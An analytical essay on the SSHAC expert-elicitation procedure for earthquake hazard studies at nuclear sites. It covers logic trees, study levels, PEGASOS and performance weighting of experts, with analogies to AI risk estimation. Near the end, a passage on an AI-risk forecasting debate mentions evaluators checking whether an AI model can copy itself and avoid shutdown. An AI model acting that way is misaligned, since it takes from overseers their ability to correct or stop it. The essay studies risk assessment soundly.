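Distance can cause even larger errors. Suppose an earthquake starts at the far end of an 80-kilometer rupture, and the site lies 5 kilometers beyond the near end. The site is 85 kilometers from the epicenter but only 5 kilometers from the rupture. Most modern ground motion models measure distance from the rupture, so the source team has to describe the faults' depth and orientation in enough detail for the analyst to calculate that distance.

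The ground motion team also needs to know the largest magnitudes and distances its models must cover. The engineers choose the smallest magnitude to include, since minor earthquakes can produce brief, sharp shaking with too little energy to matter to a structure. If that minimum is below the range a ground motion model was designed for, the team has to consider how well the model works there. Some studies have found that these models tend to overestimate shaking near the smallest magnitudes in their data.

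Teams can also count the same uncertainty twice. In the past, analysts often calculated the shaking in hard rock first, and other specialists then adjusted it for the softer ground above. But the rock calculation already included some of the variation between sites, and the adjustment could add it again. The NRC now favors doing both steps in the same SSHAC study, which makes double counting easier to avoid.

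Even with shared definitions, the two teams need to account for any dependence between their judgments. Suppose some disputed evidence about the earth's crust supports both the active source model and the strong ground motion model. The ground motion team might then give the strong model a weight of 0.1 if the quiet source model is right and 0.6 if the active one is right. The strong model's overall weight would still be 0.3, but the mean would rise from 2.24 to 2.48. A logic tree can represent this dependence with different ground motion weights on each source branch. The ground motion team would then have to understand the source models well enough to set those weights.

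For a joint node, multiplying the AI model's average test score by novices' average success rate would not show whether the model makes its errors on the step where novices fail. A biology team and a machine learning team could work separately only if they agreed on a much more detailed interface, such as a shared list of the points where novices fail.

### The four levels

All four SSHAC levels aim for the same center, body and range, and all require continuing peer review. They differ mainly in how many people take part and how those people interact.

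| Level | Evaluators | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts | How the model is put together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | About 2 | Little or none | The team builds one tree |
| 2 | More than 2 | More than 2 | Individual conversations | The team builds one tree |
| 3 | More than 5 in each team | About 4 to 7 | Workshops | Each team builds and jointly owns one tree for its subject |
| 4 | 5 to 10 experts, or 4 to 6 small teams, for each subject | 4 to 7 | Workshops | The TFI combines separate trees, often with equal weights |

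Even a Level 1 study requires a team, at least two reviewers who follow the work, and a documented intention to meet the SSHAC requirements. A lone consultant who reads the literature and calculates a hazard curve would not meet this standard. The NRC thinks many seismic hazard studies, perhaps most, would not qualify at any level.

At Level 2, the team also contacts resource and proponent experts individually, by phone or email if necessary. It documents these conversations and asks the experts to confirm in writing that the record is accurate. The team must also calculate the hazard from a preliminary model and use the results to improve the final one. Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3, because Level 3 adds the full set of workshops and larger teams. A sponsor who wants something in between can add a workshop to a Level 2 study or let reviewers observe the team's meetings.

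Levels 3 and 4 use the same workshops but handle disagreement differently. Suppose three ground motion experts would assign weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to the strong model. In a Level 3 study, they would argue until they agreed on one distribution, perhaps with a weight of 0.3. In a Level 4 study, each would keep their own tree, and combining the trees with equal weights would also give 0.3. The mean hazard would be the same, but a reader of the Level 4 report could see how far apart the experts were, because each expert's own written account appears in an appendix.

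Level 4 takes more time because the TFI meets each expert or small team separately, typically for two or three days at a time. It also tends to produce very large trees, because the experts rarely use the same structure. Even a single tree grows quickly, since ten branching points with three branches each give 59,049 paths. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of nuclear plant sites in Switzerland, had about 10²⁶ combinations, which would take about three billion years to work through one at a time at a billion calculations a second.

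Analysts can shrink a logic tree by removing branches that hardly affect the result or merging similar ones. The NRC discourages this where more computing power would make the full tree workable, because the experts might no longer recognize the model as their own. If there is no alternative, the TI team should decide how to simplify the tree. Branches that seem unimportant on their own can have a noticeable effect together.

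The sponsor chooses the level, preferably after talking to the regulator. This choice depends on how dangerous the facility could be, how uncertain and contested the science is, how closely the public is watching, and how much time and money are available. The NRC expects higher-level studies to be more likely to capture the full range of defensible interpretations, because more people test the reasoning. But it describes its comparison of the levels as subjective and based on experience.

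## What completed hazard studies show

The case for the SSHAC procedure rests mainly on completed studies. These are case histories, since nobody has run a study with separate roles and then repeated it without them, keeping everything else the same. They can show that people managed to follow the procedure, how long it took, and whether regulators used the results. They are much weaker evidence that the procedure made the hazard estimates more accurate.

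### The Livermore and EPRI studies

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Livermore covered 69 sites for the NRC, and EPRI covered most of them. Livermore questioned its experts individually, some about earthquake sources and others about ground motion. EPRI grouped its source experts into teams and questioned each team. EPRI's own analysts built a weighted combination of models for ground motion.

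The studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, but Budnitz and colleagues report that the medians were much closer. A single extreme estimate can produce this pattern, because it raises the mean far more than the median.

In the Livermore study, one ground motion expert, labeled AE5, could largely determine the top of the distribution, particularly for sites on rock. Critics questioned the assumptions in AE5's model, which used western recordings to predict shaking in the east. The US Department of Energy's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), part of a department standard, compares results with and without AE5 for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Livermore's mean for that site fell significantly in draft revised results, after its seismicity experts changed their inputs and the laboratory narrowed the range of ground motion uncertainty.

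That revision supports the committee's view that procedure caused much of the conflict, because the laboratory and the site stayed the same. But the revision happened before the SSHAC roles existed, so separating the roles cannot explain it. It also does not show which of the two original studies was closer to the truth. DOE notes that Livermore included more ground motion models, with a wider range of opinion, and a DOE working group suspected that EPRI had understated its ground motion uncertainty.

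Besides confused roles, Budnitz and colleagues found that earlier studies had spread responsibility so widely that no one was clearly accountable for the result. Experts also had too little time to argue face to face and got too little feedback on what their answers implied. For example, one parameter sets the overall number of earthquakes in a region, and another sets the ratio of small ones to large ones. If an expert gives a separate range for each, the calculation may pair values that don't belong together and produce earthquake rates the expert would reject. The expert can spot this problem when shown a plot of those rates.

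The committee tried its alternative in two ground motion workshops. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which single model they would choose. But when they assigned weights to the whole range of models, their weights were very similar. This fits the committee's view that experts can agree on how to represent a disagreement without resolving it. The weights could still be wrong, since people who have spent days discussing the same evidence may share mistakes.

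The committee also set a criterion for its own success: groups that applied the method independently should get "comparable" results, meaning that their uncertainty bands overlap. This test is lenient because the bands are usually broad, so two studies could pass even if their means were far enough apart to cause another dispute. Twelve years later, nobody had run the test, according to a US Geological Survey review by Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*.

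### PEGASOS

Switzerland's nuclear regulator required the owners of the country's four nuclear plants to commission PEGASOS as a Level 4 study. PEGASOS was the first study outside the United States to use the SSHAC guidelines. Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004) delivered the final report, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, after about four years of work.

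The study had 21 evaluators. Four teams of three assessed the earthquake sources, five individuals assessed ground motion in rock, and four more assessed how the soil at each site would change the shaking. The evaluators were all from European countries, but the facilitators came from the United States because nobody in Europe had comparable experience. The facilitators had worked on an earlier Level 4 study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. They had seen the written summaries from that study's evaluators, so they asked the evaluators in Switzerland for better ones, which the evaluators provided.

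Hanks and colleagues describe several difficulties. The source experts' work did not reach the ground motion group until late in the project, which gave that group extra work and delayed its assessments. Julian Bommer, one of the ground motion evaluators, said that he and his colleagues had spent too much time on secondary issues because they learned late which inputs affected the hazard most. The logic trees also became so complicated that people outside the project could not easily check the results. Years later, analysts built simplified versions of the Swiss and Yucca Mountain models that ran about a hundred times faster, but the evaluators neither developed nor reviewed them.

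Christian Sprecher, a co-author of the PEGASOS report, complained that under Level 4, experts were "rewarded" for adding branches and "harassed" if they had few. If so, the facilitators may have encouraged experts to express more uncertainty than they believed the evidence supported. Facilitators have reason to push overconfident experts, but deciding when to stop is hard.

### Klügel's criticism and the refined study

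Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen nuclear plant, was one of the sharpest critics of the study's method and results, although the plant's owners had helped pay for the study. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, Klügel (2005) argued that the procedure accumulated uncertainty until it exaggerated the hazard. He supported this with other calculations that he presented as tests of the results.

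Musson and colleagues (2005) replied to Klügel on behalf of the study's participants in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*. They called his arguments about uncertainty misconceived and said that his tests were simply other hazard calculations based on different and often questionable assumptions. If such a calculation gave a different answer, that would show that the assumptions mattered, but not which ones were wrong. Three members of the original SSHAC committee also published a comment, and Klügel answered his critics in the same journal.

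The replies don't fully answer Klügel's concern. Wide uncertainty usually raises the mean hazard, which is appropriate if the high branches are defensible but exaggerates the hazard if experts added them under pressure. The Swiss earthquake record is far too short to show which is true for shaking expected once every 10,000 years or less often.

Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. A high hazard estimate can mean expensive work for a plant, and several of the people defending the study had helped produce it. Outside readers could not easily judge between them, because Klügel's paper appeared before the PEGASOS report and its detailed documentation were public.

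The plant owners then sponsored a second Level 4 study to refine the first. *PEGASOS Refinement Project* (Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) summarized the results in December 2013 and was revised a year later. Four of its six authors had also written the 2004 report, so the second study did not independently repeat the first, as a test of the committee's criterion would require. Klügel (2016), in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA*, dates the whole effort from 1998 to 2015. He describes the earth scientists as working "completely independent from sponsors", so even this critic didn't accuse the owners of steering the result.

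The regulator, now called ENSI, followed the refinement project from the start with its own team of experts. It then published hazard figures from a hybrid model instead of adopting the project's results. It gave the plants until mid-2019 to update their probabilistic safety analyses and until the end of September 2020 to update their deterministic analyses, which check whether a plant can withstand specified earthquakes. Two Level 4 studies had given the regulator usable material but had not settled the hazard on their own.

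### Level 3 studies

EPRI completed the first Level 3 study in 2004 to update the ground motion models for the eastern United States. It considered Level 2 inadequate because the models would affect every nuclear site in the region, but it wanted to avoid the cost of Level 4. A TI team of three ran the study, and proponents attended workshops to review the data and models.

The roles became less distinct as the work went on. Hanks and colleagues report that the team gave feedback to the proponents as well as to its own members, and held several workshops where proponents reviewed the team's models. The project drifted into an undefined position between Levels 3 and 4. Consulting the proponents may have improved the models, but it also gave them a second chance to influence an evaluation they were supposed to stay out of.

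A larger Level 3 study began in September 2008, when the NRC, DOE and EPRI jointly commissioned a new model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States to replace the one EPRI's teams had developed in the 1980s. The TI team had about fifteen seismologists, geologists and hazard analysts. Before the workshops, the project was to build a shared geological database and merge several regional earthquake catalogs, converting all magnitudes to the same scale.

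This project also gave ownership of the model to the whole TI team, a practice the current guidelines require. Some participants in earlier studies had complained that at Level 3 the lead integrator owned the model and the other experts did not. The sponsors had planned to finish in two years, but the final report did not appear until 2012.

The Hanford study shows how the procedure works for a single site. Hanford is a former plutonium production complex in Washington State, and DOE needed a new hazard analysis after a ten-year review of the existing one. Energy Northwest, which operates a commercial nuclear plant on the same land, Columbia Generating Station, also needed a new analysis because the NRC had told western plants to carry out Level 3 studies. The two organizations jointly sponsored one study, completed in 2014, so that they could share the data, the experts and the cost.

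After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC asked every operating commercial nuclear plant in the United States to reassess its earthquake hazard. According to the NRC, the plants' owners responded with Level 3 analyses. Organizations in Canada, Spain, South Africa and Japan have also used the SSHAC process. Regulators clearly find the results usable, but the NRC's acceptance of studies that follow the SSHAC guidelines is not an independent endorsement, because the NRC sponsored the original guidelines and wrote the later ones.

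### Time and cost

The larger studies have usually taken three or four years:

| Study | Level | People evaluating the evidence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain volcanic hazard, 1996 | 4 | 10 | 3 years |
| Yucca Mountain earthquake hazard, 1998 | 4 | 18 in six source teams, 7 for ground motion | 4 years |
| PEGASOS, 2004 | 4 | 12 in four source teams, 5 for ground motion, 4 for site effects | 4 years |
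| EPRI ground motion, 2004 | 3 | 3 | 4 years |
| Yucca Mountain volcanic update, 2008 | 4 | 8 | 4 years, including one for drilling |
| Central and eastern US sources, 2012 | 3 | About 15 | More than 3 years |

EPRI chose Level 3 for its ground motion study, which meant far fewer evaluators, but the work still took as long as PEGASOS. Hanks and colleagues describe Level 4 studies as short bursts of intense work separated by long gaps, during which experts forgot much of what they had learned. They recommend compiling the data before the formal process begins and getting every expert to commit to a schedule with shorter gaps. Kevin Coppersmith, a member of the original committee, suggested that such guidance could bring a Level 4 study under one year, though all the Level 4 studies in the table took much longer.

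Costs are harder to find than durations. In 1997, Budnitz and colleagues wrote that sponsors of the most important applications could afford to spend "upwards of a million dollars or more" on the analysis and the science behind it. The 2009 review calls Level 4 costly but gives no amounts. Without cost figures for individual studies, nobody can calculate what a sponsor gained by paying for a higher level.

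The supply of experts is another limit. According to the 2009 review, several dozen people in the United States knew ground motion well, but only five or six were acknowledged leaders. The same few had appeared in one major study after another for at least twenty years. This helps explain why studies are so hard to repeat independently, since a second panel would either include many of the same people or have less expertise.

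### A small trial outside earthquake science

The NRC has also adapted some of these ideas to other subjects. Its 2024 guidance on expert elicitation draws on three pilot projects in which experts estimated inputs for risk models. Like the SSHAC guidelines, it recommends continuous peer review and discussion among experts. However, it still calls for experts to represent the views of the technical community, a goal that the current seismic guidelines have dropped.

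*Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) applied an earlier version of the guidance to a problem in human reliability. After a fault at a nuclear plant, operators may have to complete a task before damage occurs. They fail if the time they need exceeds the time they have, and both times are uncertain. The NRC wanted advice on how analysts should estimate the two times and their probability distributions.

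The organizers sent the experts about seven pages of material and held one 2.5-hour online workshop. Four NRC specialists in human reliability and two risk analysts from industry took part, and three official observers attended. Two more industry experts contributed by email. The experts shared good practices and warnings but did not estimate probabilities. The project also lacked the resources for the continuous peer review that the guidance recommends.

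Coles and colleagues concluded that the structured approach brought benefits for little extra effort. The trial shows that a small team can define its questions, brief its experts and document a discussion without taking years. But it didn't compare the approach with an ordinary meeting, and most of the experts worked for the agency that had funded the workshop. Nobody weighted competing models or produced a distribution, so the trial provides no evidence about the hardest part of a TI team's work.

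### Stability over time

Completed studies offer better evidence about whether results last. Analysts were still using the 2012 source model more than a decade later, for facilities including power plants, bridges and mine waste sites. EPRI's 2004 ground motion models, revised in 2006, also held up fairly well at one test site in Chattanooga, Tennessee. When analysts replaced them with updated ones, the total mean hazard stayed similar for peak ground acceleration but fell for slower shaking, at one cycle per second.

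Long use doesn't prove that a model is accurate. A source model that took several organizations more than three years to build is expensive to replace, and regulators and plant owners both benefit from keeping it. Stability is still valuable to plant designers, provided there is a way to notice when the evidence has changed.

Soon after the first volcanic study at Yucca Mountain, magnetic surveys in the late 1990s suggested that unrecognized volcanic centers lay buried nearby. DOE and the NRC agreed to collect more data, including new drilling, and the experts in the 2008 update made new assessments instead of adjusting the old ones. The same facilitators ran both studies, so the update was not an independent repetition of the first.

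NRC now recommends starting with a cheaper Level 1 study, in which a small team uses the latest data and models and compares the results with the existing analysis. If the differences are large, the sponsor may need to commission a new Level 3 or 4 study. If only one component is out of date, such as the earthquake catalog, a Level 2 or 3 study can revise that part. The existing study can remain in use if it still represents the defensible range.

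### Accuracy for very rare events

No completed study can show that its estimates are accurate for the events that matter most. Suppose analysts estimate the level of shaking expected once in 10,000 years at each of 69 plants, then watch the plants for forty years. If the estimates are right and the sites are independent, there is a 76% chance that no plant will experience that level. If the true frequency is ten times lower, the chance is 97%. Forty years without such shaking would therefore do little to distinguish a correct estimate of the frequency from one ten times too high.

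A related problem arose when analysts extended the results of the Yucca Mountain earthquake study to an annual frequency of 1 in 100 million, and the calculation produced extremely large ground motions. DOE then funded a five-year program on extreme shaking, in which researchers studied the physical limits of ground motion and fragile geological structures that strong shaking would have destroyed. To address the same problem, PEGASOS included maximum ground motions in its models. Physical and geological evidence can rule out some values that a logic tree allows, and it doesn't depend on how well the experts worked together.

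### Whether separating the roles made a difference

The effect of the roles is just as hard to isolate. Later studies had newer data and more computing power than those of the 1980s, and their experts spent far more time together. Any of these could have improved the results. None of the studies included a fair test, which would give two similar groups the same evidence, budget and schedule, and separate advocacy from evaluation in only one of them.

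PEGASOS didn't fully test whether proponents can become impartial evaluators. Bommer pointed out that none of the ground motion evaluators had thought of themselves mainly as ground motion modelers before the project, so they had no models of their own to give up. He thought replacing any one of them with certain difficult colleagues could have sabotaged the process. Participants in the 2009 review disagreed about whether experts could stop acting as proponents. The reviewers themselves thought that scientists who had built their reputations on proving others wrong would do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators. On this evidence, choosing evaluators carefully may matter as much as the rules.

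The studies also kept few records that could settle the question. Earlier NRC guidance on nuclear waste called for fully documenting experts' first judgments and the reasons for any later changes. DOE declined to follow it in the 2008 volcanic update, arguing that experts who had to defend an early answer would be less willing to change it. Hanks and colleagues agreed and recommended documenting only the final evaluations. That may help experts learn, but it leaves no record of how much their colleagues' questions changed their estimates.

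Hanks and his co-authors, some of whom had led the studies they reviewed, were convinced that the distributions were robust. But they accepted, as the NRC does, that a team can prove only that it followed the process.

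## What tests of expert judgment show about the division of roles

Nobody can check an estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years, but researchers can test experts on questions whose answers are known. These tests bear on several questions about the SSHAC procedure, including how to weight experts, whether experts should talk before estimating, and whether warnings about bias help. They don't compare a panel that separates advocates from evaluators with one in which the same people fill both roles, so the evidence on the division of roles is indirect.

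### How the classical model scores experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues developed the classical model in the late 1980s. It weights experts by their performance on test questions.

The analysts begin by writing calibration questions from the experts' own field. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which used the model to study foodborne disease, describes the ideal question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but will become known later. The experts need to give ranges that contain most of the answers, even if they don't know the answers themselves.

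For each question, an expert gives a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. The statistical accuracy score, often called calibration, is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

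accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in interval i, sᵢ is the actual share, and χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The table applies the formula to two invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | |
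| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |

Half of the true answers fell outside Expert B's 90% ranges, which would rarely happen to a well-calibrated expert.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges. The model therefore also scores information, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a broad background distribution. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

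An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information. If Expert B's information score were twice Expert A's, Expert A would still get about 95% of the weight. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined distribution its best score. Under this scoring rule, experts get their best expected score in the long run by stating what they really believe.

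The model then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges would be a mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely.

Weighting experts by performance can give very few people most of the influence. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions and estimated the chance that patients described in short case histories would die within 30 days. Only two participants, both surgical residents, scored above 0.05 for accuracy, and together they received 93% of the weight. The performance-weighted estimates ranged from 12% to 51% across the cases, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights. A committee choosing integrators by seniority might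 have passed over both residents.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

Good scores on the questions used to set the weights are weak evidence that the weights will work on other questions. The best test would be against the quantities the study was set up to estimate, but analysts rarely learn their true values. Researchers instead set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. With ten questions, for example, they can set the weights on eight and test them on the other two, repeat this for all 45 possible splits, and average the results.

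*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied this method to 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weights got a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of them. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about one in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

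Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, they were considerably more informative than equal weights but had a lower mean accuracy score (0.43 compared with 0.54). The better choice depends on how the estimate will be used, and an analyst worried about missing a severe outcome might prefer the wider distribution.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those of equally weighted distributions. Performance weighting therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which doesn't require scoring the experts.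 In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

Experts seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel to see how much variation luck alone would produce. The actual experts differed far more than luck could plausibly explain. Many were also poor judges of their own uncertainty. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 earlier studies were statistically accurate.

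Other researchers got weaker results with older data. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time and found that performance weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Cooke argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combination used to predict the answer. The objection is reasonable, but Cooke invented the method that he and his co-authors were testing.

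A deeper dispute is whether skill on calibration questions carries over to the questions a study needs answered. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe an exchange on this between Cooke and two critics. The critics, Bolger and Rowe, argue that calibration questions mainly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so a person who knows little but judges their ignorance well can outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over. Cross-validation can't settle the matter because it only tests whether performance on some calibration questions predicts performance on others.

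The critics' objection is especially strong for a joint node. An expert might give well-calibrated ranges for AI test scores and for novices' failure rates without understanding how an AI model's advice would change those rates. Better calibration questions would cover unpublished results from trials in which novices used AI models.

### Scores or justified arguments

A SSHAC study chooses its integrators for their knowledge, reputation and apparent impartiality. The low accuracy of many experts in Cooke's data suggests that these qualities don't guarantee good judgment about uncertainty. A TI team could answer calibration questions before its first workshop, for instance about shaking in recent earthquakes that its members had not studied. The scores would show whether the team's ranges tended to be too narrow, which a review panel with the same habit might not notice.

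NRC argues that if a quantitative test could prove that a study had captured the range of defensible interpretations, nobody would need the study. That is a good reason not to expect proof, but calibration scores still give evidence about the people making the judgments, much as an instrument's past errors give evidence about the accuracy of its next reading.

There are still good reasons for SSHAC studies to rely on argument. They use logic trees to weight scientific models, and a reader can examine the team's reasons for giving one model a weight of 0.3 but can't tell from an expert's score why that expert prefers the model. Experts are also supposed to learn during the study, so a score from the first week may not reflect their judgment a year later. The panels in Colson and Cooke's 33 studies answered only 7 to 17 calibration questions each, which is enough to detect serious overconfidence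 in 90% ranges but almost useless for judging estimates of events expected once in 10,000 years.

In its 2024 guidance on expert elicitation, NRC treats equal weights, the usual choice in a Level 4 study, as the ideal for an unbiased panel. It acknowledges that real panels may be unbalanced and that some members may cling to part of the evidence, but warns that unequal weights without a sound rationale could introduce new biases. It recommends that its staff decide in future work whether unequal weighting is ever acceptable.

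A study could combine both approaches, using scores to help select and train the integrators and arguments to set the weights on models. NRC already recommends calibration exercises as training. In one of its projects, some experts were still uncomfortable with probability distributions after the first day of the second workshop, so the organizers gave them a calibration exercise the next morning. NRC reports that the organizers thought the panel then became much better at discussing and expressing uncertainty, though this improvement was not measured. In another project, on electrical circuits damaged by fire, the exercise was about the 2012 Summer Olympics, and several panelists skipped it because they thought it was irrelevant.

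### Discussion and averaging

Integrators can combine several people's estimates through discussion or with a formula. NRC's 2024 guidance cites a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler, who found that the two approaches performed about equally well and that simple averages did well. Rae and Alexander concluded that combining several experts' judgments can improve an estimate, but found no evidence that complicated methods work better than simple ones.

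Averaging works best when experts make different mistakes. If n experts are equally uncertain and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ² is the variance for one expert. With five independent experts, averaging reduces the variance by 80%. If the correlation is 0.5, the reduction is only 40%. A discussion that leads everyone to adopt one persuasive member's assumption can raise this correlation, making the experts agree more without making them more accurate.

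Equal weighting can also waste knowledge. Hammitt and Zhang, whose work NRC summarizes, ran simulations with two well-calibrated experts, sometimes of unequal quality. Equal weights did worse than several alternatives, including relying on the better expert alone. But unlike in a simulation, analysts in a real study may have no reliable way to identify the better expert.

The number of experts who hold a view is also a poor guide to whether it is right. NRC's guidance quotes a warning about this from the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose own guidance notes that a panel's composition depends on who was selected and who agreed to take part. If every panelist's view gets the same weight, the combined result therefore depends partly on who was recruited.

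But a formula can't be used to detect that experts have answered different questions. In an NRC project on nuclear plant operators' errors, the organizers asked how likely a given condition was to cause a failure. Several experts instead estimated how often the condition occurred. The organizers explained the difference repeatedly, but one expert still misunderstood, and the lead integrator excluded that expert's answer.

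In another NRC project, on leaking valves, experts were using different definitions of "common cause failure". Nobody noticed during the individual interviews and training because everyone thought the term was familiar. The problem emerged only when the experts presented their judgments to one another. The same thing could happen with a joint node if a biologist and a machine learning expert had different ideas of what counts as a novice completing a stage, and averaging their numbers would hide the disagreement.

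NRC's 2024 guidance suggests that consensus panels might do better if members gave individual estimates before deliberating. The IDEA protocol similarly collects private estimates before and after a discussion, then averages the later ones. This lets experts correct misunderstandings without having to agree on a number. It also records how much each expert's estimate changed, which NRC's own seismic studies have generally not done.

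### Warnings about bias

In the 2018 SSHAC guidelines, NRC called awareness the most effective remedy for bias, referring to studies but naming none. In its 2024 guidance, written by different staff, NRC concluded that making experts aware of bias "seems to have little effect". The staff cited experiments published in 1982 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, and their own observations of several NRC projects.

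The 2024 conclusion has better support, although the guidance doesn't give the size of the effects in those experiments. The guidance also cites research in which people gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but only 30% to 60% of the ranges did. Experts are as prone to bias as less experienced people, and sometimes more so. Training in the rules of probability helps in some circumstances, particularly when it includes exercises and feedback. Rephrasing the problem also helps in some cases, but it takes a lot of effort.

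This most weakens the SSHAC procedure's reliance on team members to set aside their loyalties when told to. That reliance is risky because a warning may do little to help scientists judge their own models impartially. The procedure's other safeguards, such as questioning by skeptical colleagues, depend less on self-control. The NRC places most of its hope in structured teamwork of this kind, but cautions that some biases are stronger in groups than in individuals.

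Withholding information is another way to avoid relying on self-control. In early trial calculations, a TI team sees relative values, which are meant to keep it from anchoring on the actual strength of shaking. Some projects divided every value by the shaking that a reference model predicted at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. If the reference model predicted 0.3g and another model predicted 0.45g, the team would see 1 and 1.5. The team can still see the frequencies, so it can tell whether a choice matters for fairly common shaking or only for very rare shaking.

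NRC reports that several projects have done this successfully, which shows that the practice is workable but not that it made the estimates more accurate. The practice also can't remove anchors that team members bring with them, such as an earlier hazard study of the same site. Experts with little data often need a starting point. In the operator error project, the experts deliberately began with examples from their own experience and adjusted from there. In its 2024 guidance, NRC calls anchoring unavoidable in such cases and recommends training experts to adjust more carefully.

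An AI risk team could use the same technique by showing its members how much each assumption changes the expected damage while hiding the total. The members could then see which joint nodes mattered most without knowing whether the total exceeded a developer's threshold.

### Debate between committed advocates

Experts on AI risk often disagree much more than the evaluators in a hazard study. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long, structured debate would bring two opposing groups closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

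Each group had eleven members. The skeptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Everyone estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or an extreme collapse lasting at least a million years.

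The debate was unusually thorough. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Members of opposing groups met in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and summarized each other's views. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's estimates.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The debate can therefore explain only some of this small convergence. The study also had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

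The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap persisted. They also didn't expect events in the next few years to settle the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

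The debate was more successful at identifying where the groups disagreed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 30% among skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The groups also disagreed about what evidence should count most, with skeptics wanting to see dangerous behavior demonstrated and concerned participants giving more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

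These results support the SSHAC practice of learning from advocates without letting them set the weights. Waiting for the groups to agree would have been futile, and averaging their estimates would have made the answer depend on how many people from each group were invited. If every participant had held their group's final median, the average would have been about 10%. With the same medians, a panel of 16 concerned participants and 6 skeptics would have averaged about 15%, and a panel of 6 concerned participants and 16 skeptics would have averaged less than 6%.

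The experiment doesn't show that a separate team would produce a better estimate. The superforecasters were generalists, and most had no published theory of AI risk to defend, so they resembled the impartial evaluators that a SSHAC study might want. Yet they barely changed their estimates either. The organizers had selected them partly because their earlier estimates of extinction risk were below 1%, so they don't represent all generalists. Still, a person can have firm views about what counts as good evidence without a model to promote. Anyone choosing a TI team for AI risk would need to include people whose views on evidence differ, or the choice of members could determine the estimate.

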